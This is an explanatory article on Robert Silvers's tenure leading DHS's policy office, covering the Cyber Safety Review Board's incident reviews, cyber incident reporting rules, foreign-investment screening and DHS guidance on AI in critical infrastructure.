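# Robert Silvers and US Department of Homeland Security policy on AI and cyber threats

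## Silvers's career and the powers of the DHS policy office

Robert Silvers is an American lawyer who led the policy office of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from August 2021 to December 2024. In those years the department set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents, proposed rules on when companies must report such incidents, published guidance on artificial intelligence for the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, and wrote rules for its own use of AI. Silvers chaired the board and worked on some of the other measures, but several came from other officials. How much of the programme can be credited to him depends partly on his office's powers.

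DHS grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its then secretary, Noem (2026), told Congress in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* that its mission is to protect the American people and prevent terrorism. Its work ranges from borders and transport to disaster relief and cyber security. Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian computer networks and protect critical infrastructure, the 16 sectors (including energy, water, health care and finance) whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public health. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, so DHS often has to persuade them to act because it cannot order them to.

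Silvers studied at the University of Pennsylvania and New York University School of Law, clerked for a federal appeals judge and practised at large law firms. Under President Obama he was DHS deputy chief of staff and then Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy. As assistant secretary, according to NYU's faculty biography *Former Under Secretary of Homeland Security for Strategy, Policy, and Plans*, he oversaw the federal response to cyber incidents, dealings with the private sector and diplomacy on cyber security and emerging technology. He then became a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings. According to a later NYU profile, *Robert Silvers*, he founded and chaired his firm's artificial intelligence practice before returning to government in 2021, so his professional interest in AI predates the surge in federal AI policy that followed ChatGPT. In January 2021 press reports named Silvers as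 the White House's choice to run CISA, but that job went to Jen Easterly and President Biden nominated Silvers to lead the policy office instead.

Silvers took the oath on 10 August 2021. The Record's *Senior DHS official who launched cyber safety review board departs* reported that he had told staff before Thanksgiving that his last day would be 18 December 2024, and a DHS spokesperson confirmed the departure. Some accounts date his tenure "2021–2025", which is wrong by about a month. The difference matters for attribution because anything DHS issued between his departure and the inauguration on 20 January 2025 came out under an acting under secretary, Robert Paschall. Christopher Pratt followed, also as acting head, in March 2025. Robert Law, whose nomination hearing appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-105* (2025), has held the post since September 2025. Silvers is now a partner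 at the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### The policy office and its limits

The policy office, formally the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, gets its powers from a section of the U.S. Code of the same name, which Congress enacted in December 2016. The section makes the under secretary the principal policy adviser to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The under secretary also leads and coordinates policy and strategic planning across the department, manages its leadership councils, handles its international engagement and takes on whatever else the secretary assigns. The law does not list cyber security or AI among these functions, so Silvers's work on both was based on his general policy role, the secretary's assignments, and separate laws and presidential orders.

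Heads of the department's components, such as the Coast Guard and US Customs and Border Protection, must coordinate with the office when they set or change policy, but the section does not give the under secretary the power to overrule them.

The fullest account of how the policy office works from day to day is *Homeland Security* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. At that time the office chaired two steering committees, one that coordinated all department-level strategies and policies and another on operational planning. Senior executives from every operational component sat on both. The office also represented DHS in White House policy committees and prepared the positions that the secretary took to the National Security Council. After a nerve-agent poisoning in Britain, for example, its staff gathered information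 from across the department and prepared a recommendation for the secretary to present to the council.

Staff could start their own projects, although they told GAO that these had the lowest priority. One began when DHS noticed small online sellers shipping goods through carriers that its monitoring did not cover. The office wrote a strategy for giving customs officers information about those parcels before the parcels left for the United States. The office also ran a few programmes directly, including the one that lets citizens of certain countries visit without a visa. By Silvers's time, the office had about 300 people.

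GAO judged the office effective at coordinating strategy but much less effective at coordinating policy. DHS had no written criteria for when the office should lead on a policy that affected several components. The secretary's office often assigned the lead by email, case by case, and a component that was given the lead tended to keep it. One component had spent significant time and money on a policy and was preparing to implement it when the policy office found out and asked it to stop, so that the office could write a department-wide version. Officials at four of the eight operational components said that counsellors to the secretary sometimes ran efforts that seemed to be the policy office's responsibility. GAO recommended a formal delegation of authority defining the office's role. DHS agreed, though an earlier attempt at one had stalled when the department's leadership changed.

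These findings describe the office three years before Silvers arrived, when it had no Senate-confirmed head. Chad Wolf became the first in 2019, and Silvers was the second. A confirmed under secretary who had influence with the secretary may well have had an easier time. The audit also contains little about relations with CISA, because its structured interviews covered the eight operational components and CISA's predecessor was classed as a support component.

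The formal boundary with CISA is clearer. Friedman (2025), in *CISA nominee Plankey backs reauthorizing info-sharing law amid questions over censorship*, reported that Sean Plankey, nominated that year to lead the agency, described its mandate to senators as securing the computer systems of civilian federal agencies and protecting critical infrastructure. CISA has its own director and technical staff, and it issues binding security directives to civilian agencies. The under secretary for policy can shape the department's position on a cyber question but does not command the people who respond to an attack. The chief information officer, on the management side of the department, is responsible for DHS's own computer systems, including the AI tools that run on them. The secretary oversees all of these officials, and Alejandro Mayorkas held that post throughout Silvers's tenure.

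When Congress gave the policy office an assistant secretary for trade and economic security in 2022, it stated that the change did not diminish the authority of any other DHS officer.

Official biographies are less careful about Silvers's role. Hope Global Forums' *Robert Silvers*, a conference speaker biography, describes him as responsible for "driving DHS's direction across all of its missions", including AI safety. GAO's evidence supports a weaker claim than "driving". A DHS document on AI from these years could have come from Silvers's staff, CISA, the chief information officer or Mayorkas's own advisers, and only the details of each document can show which.

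### Foreign investment and telecoms licences

The policy office's leaders also took part in decisions about particular companies. DHS sits on two committees of federal agencies that screen foreign involvement in American business for security risks. Chan (2021), in *CFIUS, Team Telecom and China*, described the committees as increasingly important to government efforts to counter potential threats from Chinese companies.

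The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller investments. The U.S. Department of the Treasury drew up its current rules under a 2018 statute, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which extended the committee's reach to certain minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A review goes roughly as follows:

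1. The parties file either a short declaration or a full notice describing the buyer, the target and the deal. Most filings are voluntary, but some investments in critical technology, and some by foreign governments, require one.
2. Treasury circulates the filing to the member agencies and usually picks one with relevant expertise to lead the case alongside it. The intelligence agencies supply an assessment of the threat that the buyer poses.
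3. The committee has 30 days to assess a declaration. A full notice gets a 45-day review, and a harder case can go on to a 45-day investigation.
4. The committee can clear the deal or negotiate conditions, such as limits on who may see customer data. If no conditions would be enough, it can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and may block the deal or order the buyer to sell.

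DHS contributes mostly at the second and fourth steps, and its work continues after the deal has closed. Its specialist unit is Foreign Investment Risk Management. Inside Global Tech's *Janine Slade* profiles a former deputy director of the unit, who advised the department's leaders and components on cases, negotiated measures to reduce the risk and helped check that companies kept to their agreements. DHS can argue for a condition or a refusal, but it is one of several participants and cannot block a deal by itself.

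Team Telecom does a similar job for communications licences. When a company with significant foreign ownership applies to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to run a telecoms service in the United States, or to link the country to a foreign network, the FCC refers the application to Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs the group, whose members are the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. A 2020 executive order formalized the group and gave it 120 days for an initial review and a further 90 if the case needs closer review.

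According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom*, the group can then advise the FCC that the licence raises no security or law-enforcement risk, or recommend that the FCC grant it with conditions or refuse it. Team Telecom can also reopen an existing licence to look for new risks or to deal with a company that has broken its conditions, and can recommend that the FCC revoke it. The FCC makes the decision in each case.

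Silvers's work on CFIUS is well attested only in general terms. The later NYU profile calls him DHS's senior official on the committee and credits him with reviewing "hundreds of billions of dollars in foreign investments", but it names no deal. The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so DHS's position in a given case seldom becomes public, and the total does not show how often Silvers pressed for conditions or a refusal. He had also prepared companies for CFIUS reviews while in private practice. The profile does not mention Team Telecom, where DHS also has a seat, and no known case or statement shows what Silvers himself did there.

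### Silvers before Congress

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held Silvers's nomination hearing on 27 May 2021 and considered two other DHS nominees the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the main business lobby, wrote the day before to urge his swift confirmation, citing his earlier service at the department and his record of working with different interests.

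Two recent attacks dominated the discussion of cyber security. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence had broken into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to widely used network software. Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, pointed out that DHS was among the victims. Less than three weeks before the hearing, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), and the company shut down a fuel line that supplies much of the East Coast.

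MeriTalk's *DHS Nominees Pledge to Elevate US Cybersecurity* reported that Silvers told the senators the attacks showed how urgent it was to secure critical infrastructure and federal networks, and promised to concentrate on that work. He saw Biden's new executive order on cyber security and the powers Congress had recently granted as a strong foundation. He also asked the department to look further ahead, to threats from the adoption of advanced technologies, to economic security and to competition with China "in the century ahead". AI would fit under advanced technologies, though MeriTalk's account does not mention it.

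The exchanges that followed were friendly and not very specific. Discussing Colonial Pipeline, Silvers stressed that an attack on one organisation can hurt many people downstream, and said that DHS and other agencies should use every tool "available and appropriate" against such threats. Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, raised the shortage of cyber security workers in government. Silvers called it a national security issue and offered to work with her on bringing more people into DHS and, through it, into private companies. Another nominee, John Tien, made the sharpest point about regulation when he observed that Colonial Pipeline had not been required to tell CISA about the attack.

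The committee approved all three nominees. Courtney and Sadek reported in *Biden Homeland Nominees Advance Despite GOP Border Concerns* that a Republican senator was holding up the next stage in the full Senate and demanding that Biden visit the southern border, a demand that had little to do with Silvers's record. The Senate confirmed Silvers on 5 August by unanimous consent, a procedure without a recorded vote. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in a one-sentence statement in the Congressional Record's *Confirmation of Robert Peter Silvers* (2021) that he would have voted no, but gave no reason.

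The public record contains little testimony by Silvers after that. Mayorkas and the heads of CISA were the department's usual witnesses on cyber security, and what they told Congress is poor evidence of what Silvers thought. One well-documented later appearance was on 11 July 2023, when he testified about forced labour to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a body of legislators and officials that monitors human rights in China. He spoke partly as chair of the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, which includes DHS, five other departments and the US Trade Representative.

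In *Corporate Complicity*, Silvers (2023) explained how the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act works. The law presumes that goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region are the product of forced labour, and bars their import unless the importer can show otherwise. The same presumption covers companies on a list that Silvers's task force keeps. Customs officers decide which shipments to stop, and they had targeted more than 4,200, worth over $1.4 billion, in about a year. The policy office had more power here than in most of its work, because Congress had backed the task force's list with a legal penalty.

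As evidence that importers were responding, Silvers cited a supply-chain data company's finding that transactions from suppliers the law might affect had fallen by about 40 per cent. He called such data early. The figure also cannot show how much of the trade had moved to other routes, and Silvers warned about small, low-value parcels, which reach customs with less information.

Silvers said very little about technology in his testimony. Customs officers were using data models to choose which shipments to inspect, and DHS was testing AI and machine-learning tools with industry to trace supply chains faster and improve the analysis. He gave no results from those tests. He spent more time on funding. The law had come with no extra money for enforcement, and DHS had moved resources from other work to cover it.

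## Reviewing cyber incidents and requiring companies to report them

Silvers's clearest personal role in DHS's cyber work was chairing the Cyber Safety Review Board from its launch in February 2022 until he left the department. The board published the lessons of each incident it reviewed so that others could learn from them. Security specialists had wanted something like it for decades, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes to help the whole industry prevent future ones.

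Before the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) existed, the victim, the police or a regulator might investigate a serious breach, but each had its own narrow purpose. In a podcast interview, Pell, Silvers and Patja's *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024), Silvers said that nobody before then had asked "what happened here and what can we all learn?"

### How the board worked

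President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, five days after the Colonial Pipeline attack, in Executive Order 14028. The order reserved seats for the Departments of Defense and Justice, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, and for people from cyber security and software companies. One of the board's two leaders had to come from government and the other from the private sector. Silvers became chair, and Heather Adkins, a vice-president for security engineering at Google, deputy chair. Nextgov's *DHS Official to Chair Biden-ordered Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that Silvers and the director of CISA could appoint up to 20 members. In 2023 the board had 15.

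The board reviewed incidents assigned to it rather than choosing its own. Under the order, the secretary of homeland security had to convene it after any incident serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group, or when the president asked. The secretary could also convene it at any other time. By 2024, Silvers said, either the secretary or the director of CISA could commission a review. They looked for an incident that had done a lot of damage, that exposed a weakness others could fix, and that nobody had yet studied in depth.

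The board then sent out formal requests for information and interviewed experts, but nobody had to answer. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) wrote that its first review relied on voluntary participation and that CISA supplied the board's staff and resources. Members had to be eligible for a security clearance, and they sometimes met in secure rooms to read classified material, though Silvers said that the vast majority of the evidence in the first three reviews was unclassified. The recommendations went to the secretary, who passed them to the president through the national security adviser. DHS also published the reports, but the board could not make anyone follow its advice.

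### Log4j and Lapsus$

The first review, which ran from February to July 2022, covered Log4j, free software that programmers build into larger programs to record what those programs do. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had discovered a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines, and the flaw became public in December 2021. Log4j was inside thousands of other products, so many organisations did not know whether they were using it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* records contact with nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Representatives of the Chinese government were among those who appeared before the board.

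The board found that attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw less than experts predicted, but that cleaning up had still taken a lot of work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on it. The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Its 19 recommendations covered the remaining Log4j risk, ordinary security practice, better ways of building software and longer-term investment. The board also wanted more money and security help for the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

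The estimate of how often attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw was weaker than it looked. HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations* reported the board's finding that many organisations did not collect information on whether anyone had exploited Log4j against them, and that those that did seldom had to report it.

The second review, published in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into several large technology companies and demanded money. The board found that they had used fairly simple methods against firms with substantial defences. They took over victims' phone numbers to intercept login codes sent by text message, tricked or bribed employees, and went through suppliers. The board urged companies to give up text-message codes and move towards passwordless logins. It wanted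 federal regulators to press phone companies to prevent number hijacking, and asked Congress to consider funding programmes that steer young people away from cybercrime.

### The Microsoft Exchange Online review

In the summer of 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of senior American officials who dealt with China. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. Silvers put the total at about 500 accounts in 22 organisations. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025).

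The hackers had obtained a signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key so that its other systems will accept it. Anyone who holds the key can forge tokens and get in without logging in. Two further failures at Microsoft made this key especially valuable. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and should have retired it long before 2023. The key was also meant only for personal accounts, but Microsoft's systems accepted tokens signed with it for company and government accounts too.

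The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had written its own alerts for unusual activity in its mailboxes, and when one went off, its staff investigated and told Microsoft. Silvers conceded that "the horse was out of the barn" by the time CISA and the FBI joined in.

The board's 34-page report, dated 20 March 2024 and published in early April, was unusually blunt for a government document about a major supplier. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its central judgement that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

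The board compared Microsoft with its competitors to decide whether the company could have prevented the attack. Storm-0558 had links to Operation Aurora, the 2009 break-in at Google and other firms, and to a 2011 attack on the security company RSA. The board interviewed the major American cloud providers and found that many had responded to those attacks by redesigning how they check identities and protect keys. Microsoft had not adopted some of the same controls. This comparison is better evidence than hindsight about one company because it shows that other large providers could run these protections.

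In September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. By November the company had told the board that this was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Silvers said the delay mattered because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also believe it had fixed the flaw. When the board finished its review, Microsoft had dozens of theories about how the hackers obtained the key but had confirmed none of them.

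Some of the recommendations were for Microsoft alone. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to take personal charge of security and hold senior managers accountable for it. Other recommendations set out basic practices for every cloud provider in areas such as authentication, record-keeping and telling customers about incidents. Silvers announced that CISA would assess the providers against these practices every year and publish the results. Taking part would be voluntary, but CISA would name any company that refused, which Silvers expected to be a strong incentive.

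Microsoft accepted the findings, and its president, Brad Smith, took responsibility for every issue in the report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. It also published a technical plan that addressed each recommendation. About two weeks after Microsoft announced the plan, Silvers called the response "serious and well-received" at DHS, but added that a lot of work remained. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to replace old systems. Joyce had served on the board and led cyber security at the NSA, so his view is informed, but it dates from the same spring.

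### The dispute over independence

Unlike the NTSB, an independent agency with full-time members, the Cyber Safety Review Board was a part-time panel inside DHS, chaired by a DHS official. CISA supplied its staff, and CISA's director could commission reviews and helped choose members. Yet the order asked the board to assess federal agencies' responses to incidents, and CISA, the FBI and the NSA were usually among the responders. In the Microsoft case, CISA already had a team working inside the State Department. Mayorkas had also exempted the board from the law that opens most federal advisory committees to public view, citing the sensitive material the board would handle.

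The private members posed a different problem, because the people who know most about cloud security tend to work for companies that sell it. The founding members included a Microsoft lawyer, who left the company before the Exchange review, and an executive from the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

Silvers answered that private members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. Every member disclosed their assets and income to DHS, and career ethics lawyers checked for conflicts before each review. Adkins stood aside from the Microsoft review because Google competes with Microsoft. A handful of others also stood aside, leaving 12 members. Dmitri Alperovitch took over as deputy chair. He did not work for a rival at the time, but he had co-founded CrowdStrike, whose security products compete with Microsoft's, so the recusals did not remove every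 possible objection.

The Microsoft report is good evidence that the board would criticise a powerful company. It is weaker evidence about whether a panel chaired by a DHS official would be as hard on DHS, because none of the three reviews focused on the department's own failures.

Biden's order required the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with SolarWinds, which had hit DHS itself, and to report within 90 days. The board began with Log4j instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. DHS said this was because government and industry had already studied SolarWinds closely. That reasoning fits the criteria Silvers later described, but the order made no exception for incidents that had already been studied. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, pointed out in 2024 that the Russian hackers had also exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, so a SolarWinds review might have examined the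 company's security before the Exchange intrusion. Some later accounts credit the board with a SolarWinds report, but *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, CISA's index of the board's work, lists only Log4j, Lapsus$ and Microsoft.

Critics had asked from the start for the board to have the power to compel evidence, and Silvers agreed. In April 2023 the board voted to send Congress a draft law that would give the board a permanent legal basis, its own funding and subpoena power. The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board* covered his case for the law at a security conference that week, where he said the board would rarely need a subpoena because the NTSB has the same power and "almost never uses it". A year later he gave a more concrete reason, which was that some of the victim companies had refused to cooperate in one of the board's early reviews.

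Some members of Congress worried about letting private citizens issue government subpoenas to other companies. Silvers proposed that only the board's federal members vote on subpoenas, and that approval require more than a simple majority of them. This would have dealt with the private members' conflict of interest while giving the agencies more control. Subpoenas would not have solved every problem, however, since the board did not learn how the hackers got the key even though, according to Silvers, Microsoft had answered all its questions as well as it could.

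Alperovitch later went further than the DHS proposal and said the board should be an independent body with full-time members.

### The Salt Typhoon review and the end of the board

In a May 2024 interview, Stephanie Pell raised the risk that, without a statute establishing the board, a later administration could simply stop using it. Silvers replied that both parties liked the board's work and that he expected support for making it permanent. Congress did not pass the bill. In spring 2024, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, reappointed Silvers and Adkins for a second term.

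The board's fourth review began in late 2024 and concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecoms companies. The hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was wiretapping, so China could have learned which of its spies the United States had identified. They could also listen to some calls and had targeted people close to Donald Trump and JD Vance. Silvers left DHS within weeks of the review's start.

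On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* quoted the memo, in which Huffman cited the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. He invited the outgoing members to reapply. The memo also removed the members of the separate AI Safety and Security Board. It left the Cyber Safety Review Board in place but without members, so the board could not continue its work.

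Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the decision, saying new leaders should be able to choose new members or decide whether the board was the best way to investigate intrusions. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing members was fairly standard when administrations change, but she regretted anything that delayed the Salt Typhoon inquiry. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of trying to "stack" the board with loyalists.

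The harm to the inquiry is hard to measure because the review was still at an early stage, as one dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, thought new members would probably have to start again, because interview notes do not capture everything that the people in the room understood. Brookings compared the decision to halting an NTSB investigation after a plane crash. The two bodies had similar purposes, but Congress never gave this board the legal foundation it had given the NTSB.

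Four Democratic senators asked DHS to restore the board in a letter released on 30 May 2025 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*). They wrote that ending the review had deprived the public of a full account of how the hackers got in. DHS's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, had told senators in February that the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time". DHS appears not to have formed a new board by late 2026, and the Microsoft report is still the board's last.

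### Mandatory incident reporting

The board had found during its Log4j review that the government often could not tell how many organisations an attack had hit. Congress had already begun to address this in March 2022, when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), partly because of the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the law more urgent, because officials feared that cyberattacks would spread to American infrastructure.

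CIRCIA requires a covered organisation to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA can then look for patterns across reports and warn other likely targets. If CISA thinks an organisation has failed to report, it can ask for the information, issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer, and refer the case to the Justice Department. Congress gave CISA a power to compel information similar to the one Silvers wanted for the board, though only for collecting reports.

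These duties do not take effect until CISA issues a final rule defining which organisations and incidents the law covers. CISA has written that rule, while Silvers mainly helped address a related problem. Many companies already had to report cyber incidents to other regulators, with different deadlines, forms and definitions. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a significant incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is significant, while a CIRCIA report goes to CISA in confidence.

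CIRCIA created a Cyber Incident Reporting Council of federal agencies to sort out overlapping reporting requirements, and Silvers chaired it. In a report to Congress in September 2023, the council counted 52 federal requirements, 45 in force and seven proposed. It recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, a common deadline (72 hours in most cases) and a common form, and that they study whether to create a single website for all reports. It also wanted companies to be allowed to delay public announcements that could harm national security or an investigation. But the council could not rewrite other agencies' rules, and some requirements came from statutes that only Congress could change.

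CISA published its draft CIRCIA rule in April 2024. It would have covered organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they were too large to count as small businesses or met sector-specific tests. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* puts the estimated total at 316,244. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the work involved and match the rule more closely to existing federal requirements. Silvers's council had tried to settle the last of these complaints, but utilities were still raising it in 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* recounts them telling officials that a single incident could mean reports to several agencies.

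The companies had a reasonable point about duplication, since staff who are filling in several forms during an attack have less time to stop it. But a much narrower rule would again leave CISA relying on voluntary reports for some of its information about incidents.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It had already moved its target to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). A funding lapse at DHS then postponed public meetings about the rule and pushed the date back again. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

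The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and there has been no later report of its release. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that month, but filling it in is still voluntary for most companies. Major pipeline operators are an exception, because soon after the attack on Colonial the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, ordered them to report incidents to CISA.

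## DHS guidance on AI in critical infrastructure and AI-enabled weapons threats

DHS had no general power over how private companies used AI, so it relied mostly on advice. In early October 2023, Silvers said the department was already preparing guidance for infrastructure operators (Edwards, 2023, *DHS Working on Secure AI Tech Deployment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Companies*). He wanted AI systems to be adequately tested, to involve a human in certain decisions, and to fail "safely, not catastrophically". On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required DHS to issue the guidance and gave it several other tasks.

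### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House assigned these tasks to the secretary of homeland security, who could pass them to any part of the department. The main ones on infrastructure and weapons were:

| Task | Deadline | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect assessments of AI risks in each infrastructure sector | 90 days, then every year | The federal agencies responsible for each sector, with CISA looking for risks that crossed sectors |
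| Write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators | 180 days | CISA |
| Test AI tools that find and fix flaws in civilian government software | 180 days, with a report at 270 | CISA |
| Evaluate whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 180 days | DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | None | Secretary Mayorkas |

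Biden intended the voluntary guidelines, or suitable parts of them, to become mandatory. Within 240 days of their completion, the national security adviser and the White House budget director were to coordinate this work among the agencies with authority over infrastructure.

It is hard to tell how much of this work Silvers did himself. At a technology policy conference in February 2024, his interviewer said that much of the order "falls on your shoulders" (State of the Net, *Fireside Chat with Under Secretary Robert Silvers* (2024)). Silvers said "we" would write guidance for infrastructure companies and AI developers and reduce the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. His office coordinated policy across the department, so he may well have influenced all of the work, but CISA and the weapons office produced the documents.

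### National Security Memorandum 22

On 30 April 2024 Biden also replaced the federal government's 2013 policy on protecting infrastructure with the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024). The memorandum kept the secretary of homeland security in charge of the national effort and made CISA's director the national coordinator. Each of the 16 sectors has a lead agency that deals with its companies day to day. DHS leads eight sectors alone, including communications, dams and information technology, and shares two more. The Department of Energy leads on energy, the Treasury on finance, the Department of Health and Human Services on health care and the Environmental Protection Agency on water.

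Every two years, each lead agency was to assess the risks in its sector and write a plan to reduce them. CISA would assess risks that could spread between sectors, such as a power cut that shuts down water pumps. The secretary would then combine the results into a national plan for the president.

The memorandum's text does not mention AI, although Biden told the lead agencies to include "emerging technology" in their risk work. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), names AI among the new technologies that gave the country a chance to build better infrastructure. In June, Mayorkas went further in the strategic guidance that the memorandum required from him, which treated AI as part of the wider threat to digital networks, according to Nextgov's *DHS highlights AI as a threat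 and asset to critical infrastructure* (2024). The guidance set priorities for the next two years, according to HSToday's *DHS Outlines National Priorities for Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, so lead agencies had a reason to include AI in their sector plans.

Biden wrote that voluntary measures had reduced risk over the previous decade, but that "more must be done". He told agencies to set minimum security requirements and to identify where they lacked the legal power to enforce them.

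### The April 2024 guidelines

DHS published its AI guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators on 29 April 2024, the day before Biden signed the memorandum. CISA started from the sector assessments agencies had completed in January. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reported that the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories such as forecasting, detecting unusual events and automating routine work. Most of the common uses involved predictive AI rather than systems that generate text or images. Companies had mainly added AI to tasks already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later.

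CISA divided the risks into three kinds:

- **Attacks using AI.** An attacker uses AI to plan or carry out a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure, or to make an existing method work better.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** An attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from, feeds it misleading inputs, knocks it offline or extracts private information from it.
- **Failures of design or implementation.** An AI system causes harm with no attacker involved. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists causes such as poor maintenance, statistical bias and staff who trust the system too much or too little.

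Design failures and attacks need different defences. A water company could keep every intruder out of its network and still cause a shortage if it relied on a forecasting system whose training data included no severe drought.

To reduce these risks, CISA adapted the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for any organisation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an operator decides who is responsible for AI risk and makes safety a priority for its leaders. Under "map", it identifies where it uses AI and what could go wrong there. Under "measure", it chooses ways to test and track those risks. Under "manage", it puts controls in place, starting with the most serious risks. For the water company, this could mean making an executive responsible for the forecasting system, listing the decisions that depend on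 it, checking its forecasts against past droughts and requiring an engineer to approve large changes in supply.

Many operators buy AI rather than build it and cannot inspect everything inside the product. CISA advised them to find out where they depended on their vendors and agree who would handle each risk, according to the security company Duo. The guidelines covered all 16 sectors, so operators still had to work out how to apply the advice to a dam or a hospital.

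### The AI Safety and Security Board

Mayorkas announced the AI Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. He chaired it and said he had helped choose its members. The board was to meet every quarter and advise DHS and infrastructure companies on using AI safely and preparing for disruptions that AI might cause.

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the board's 22 founding members, 13 of whom ran large companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The other nine were civil rights leaders, researchers, the head of an AI-testing non-profit, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and President Biden's science adviser. Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum had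 seats, but no electric utility, water company, hospital or bank did. The board therefore had much more experience building AI than running the services it was supposed to protect.

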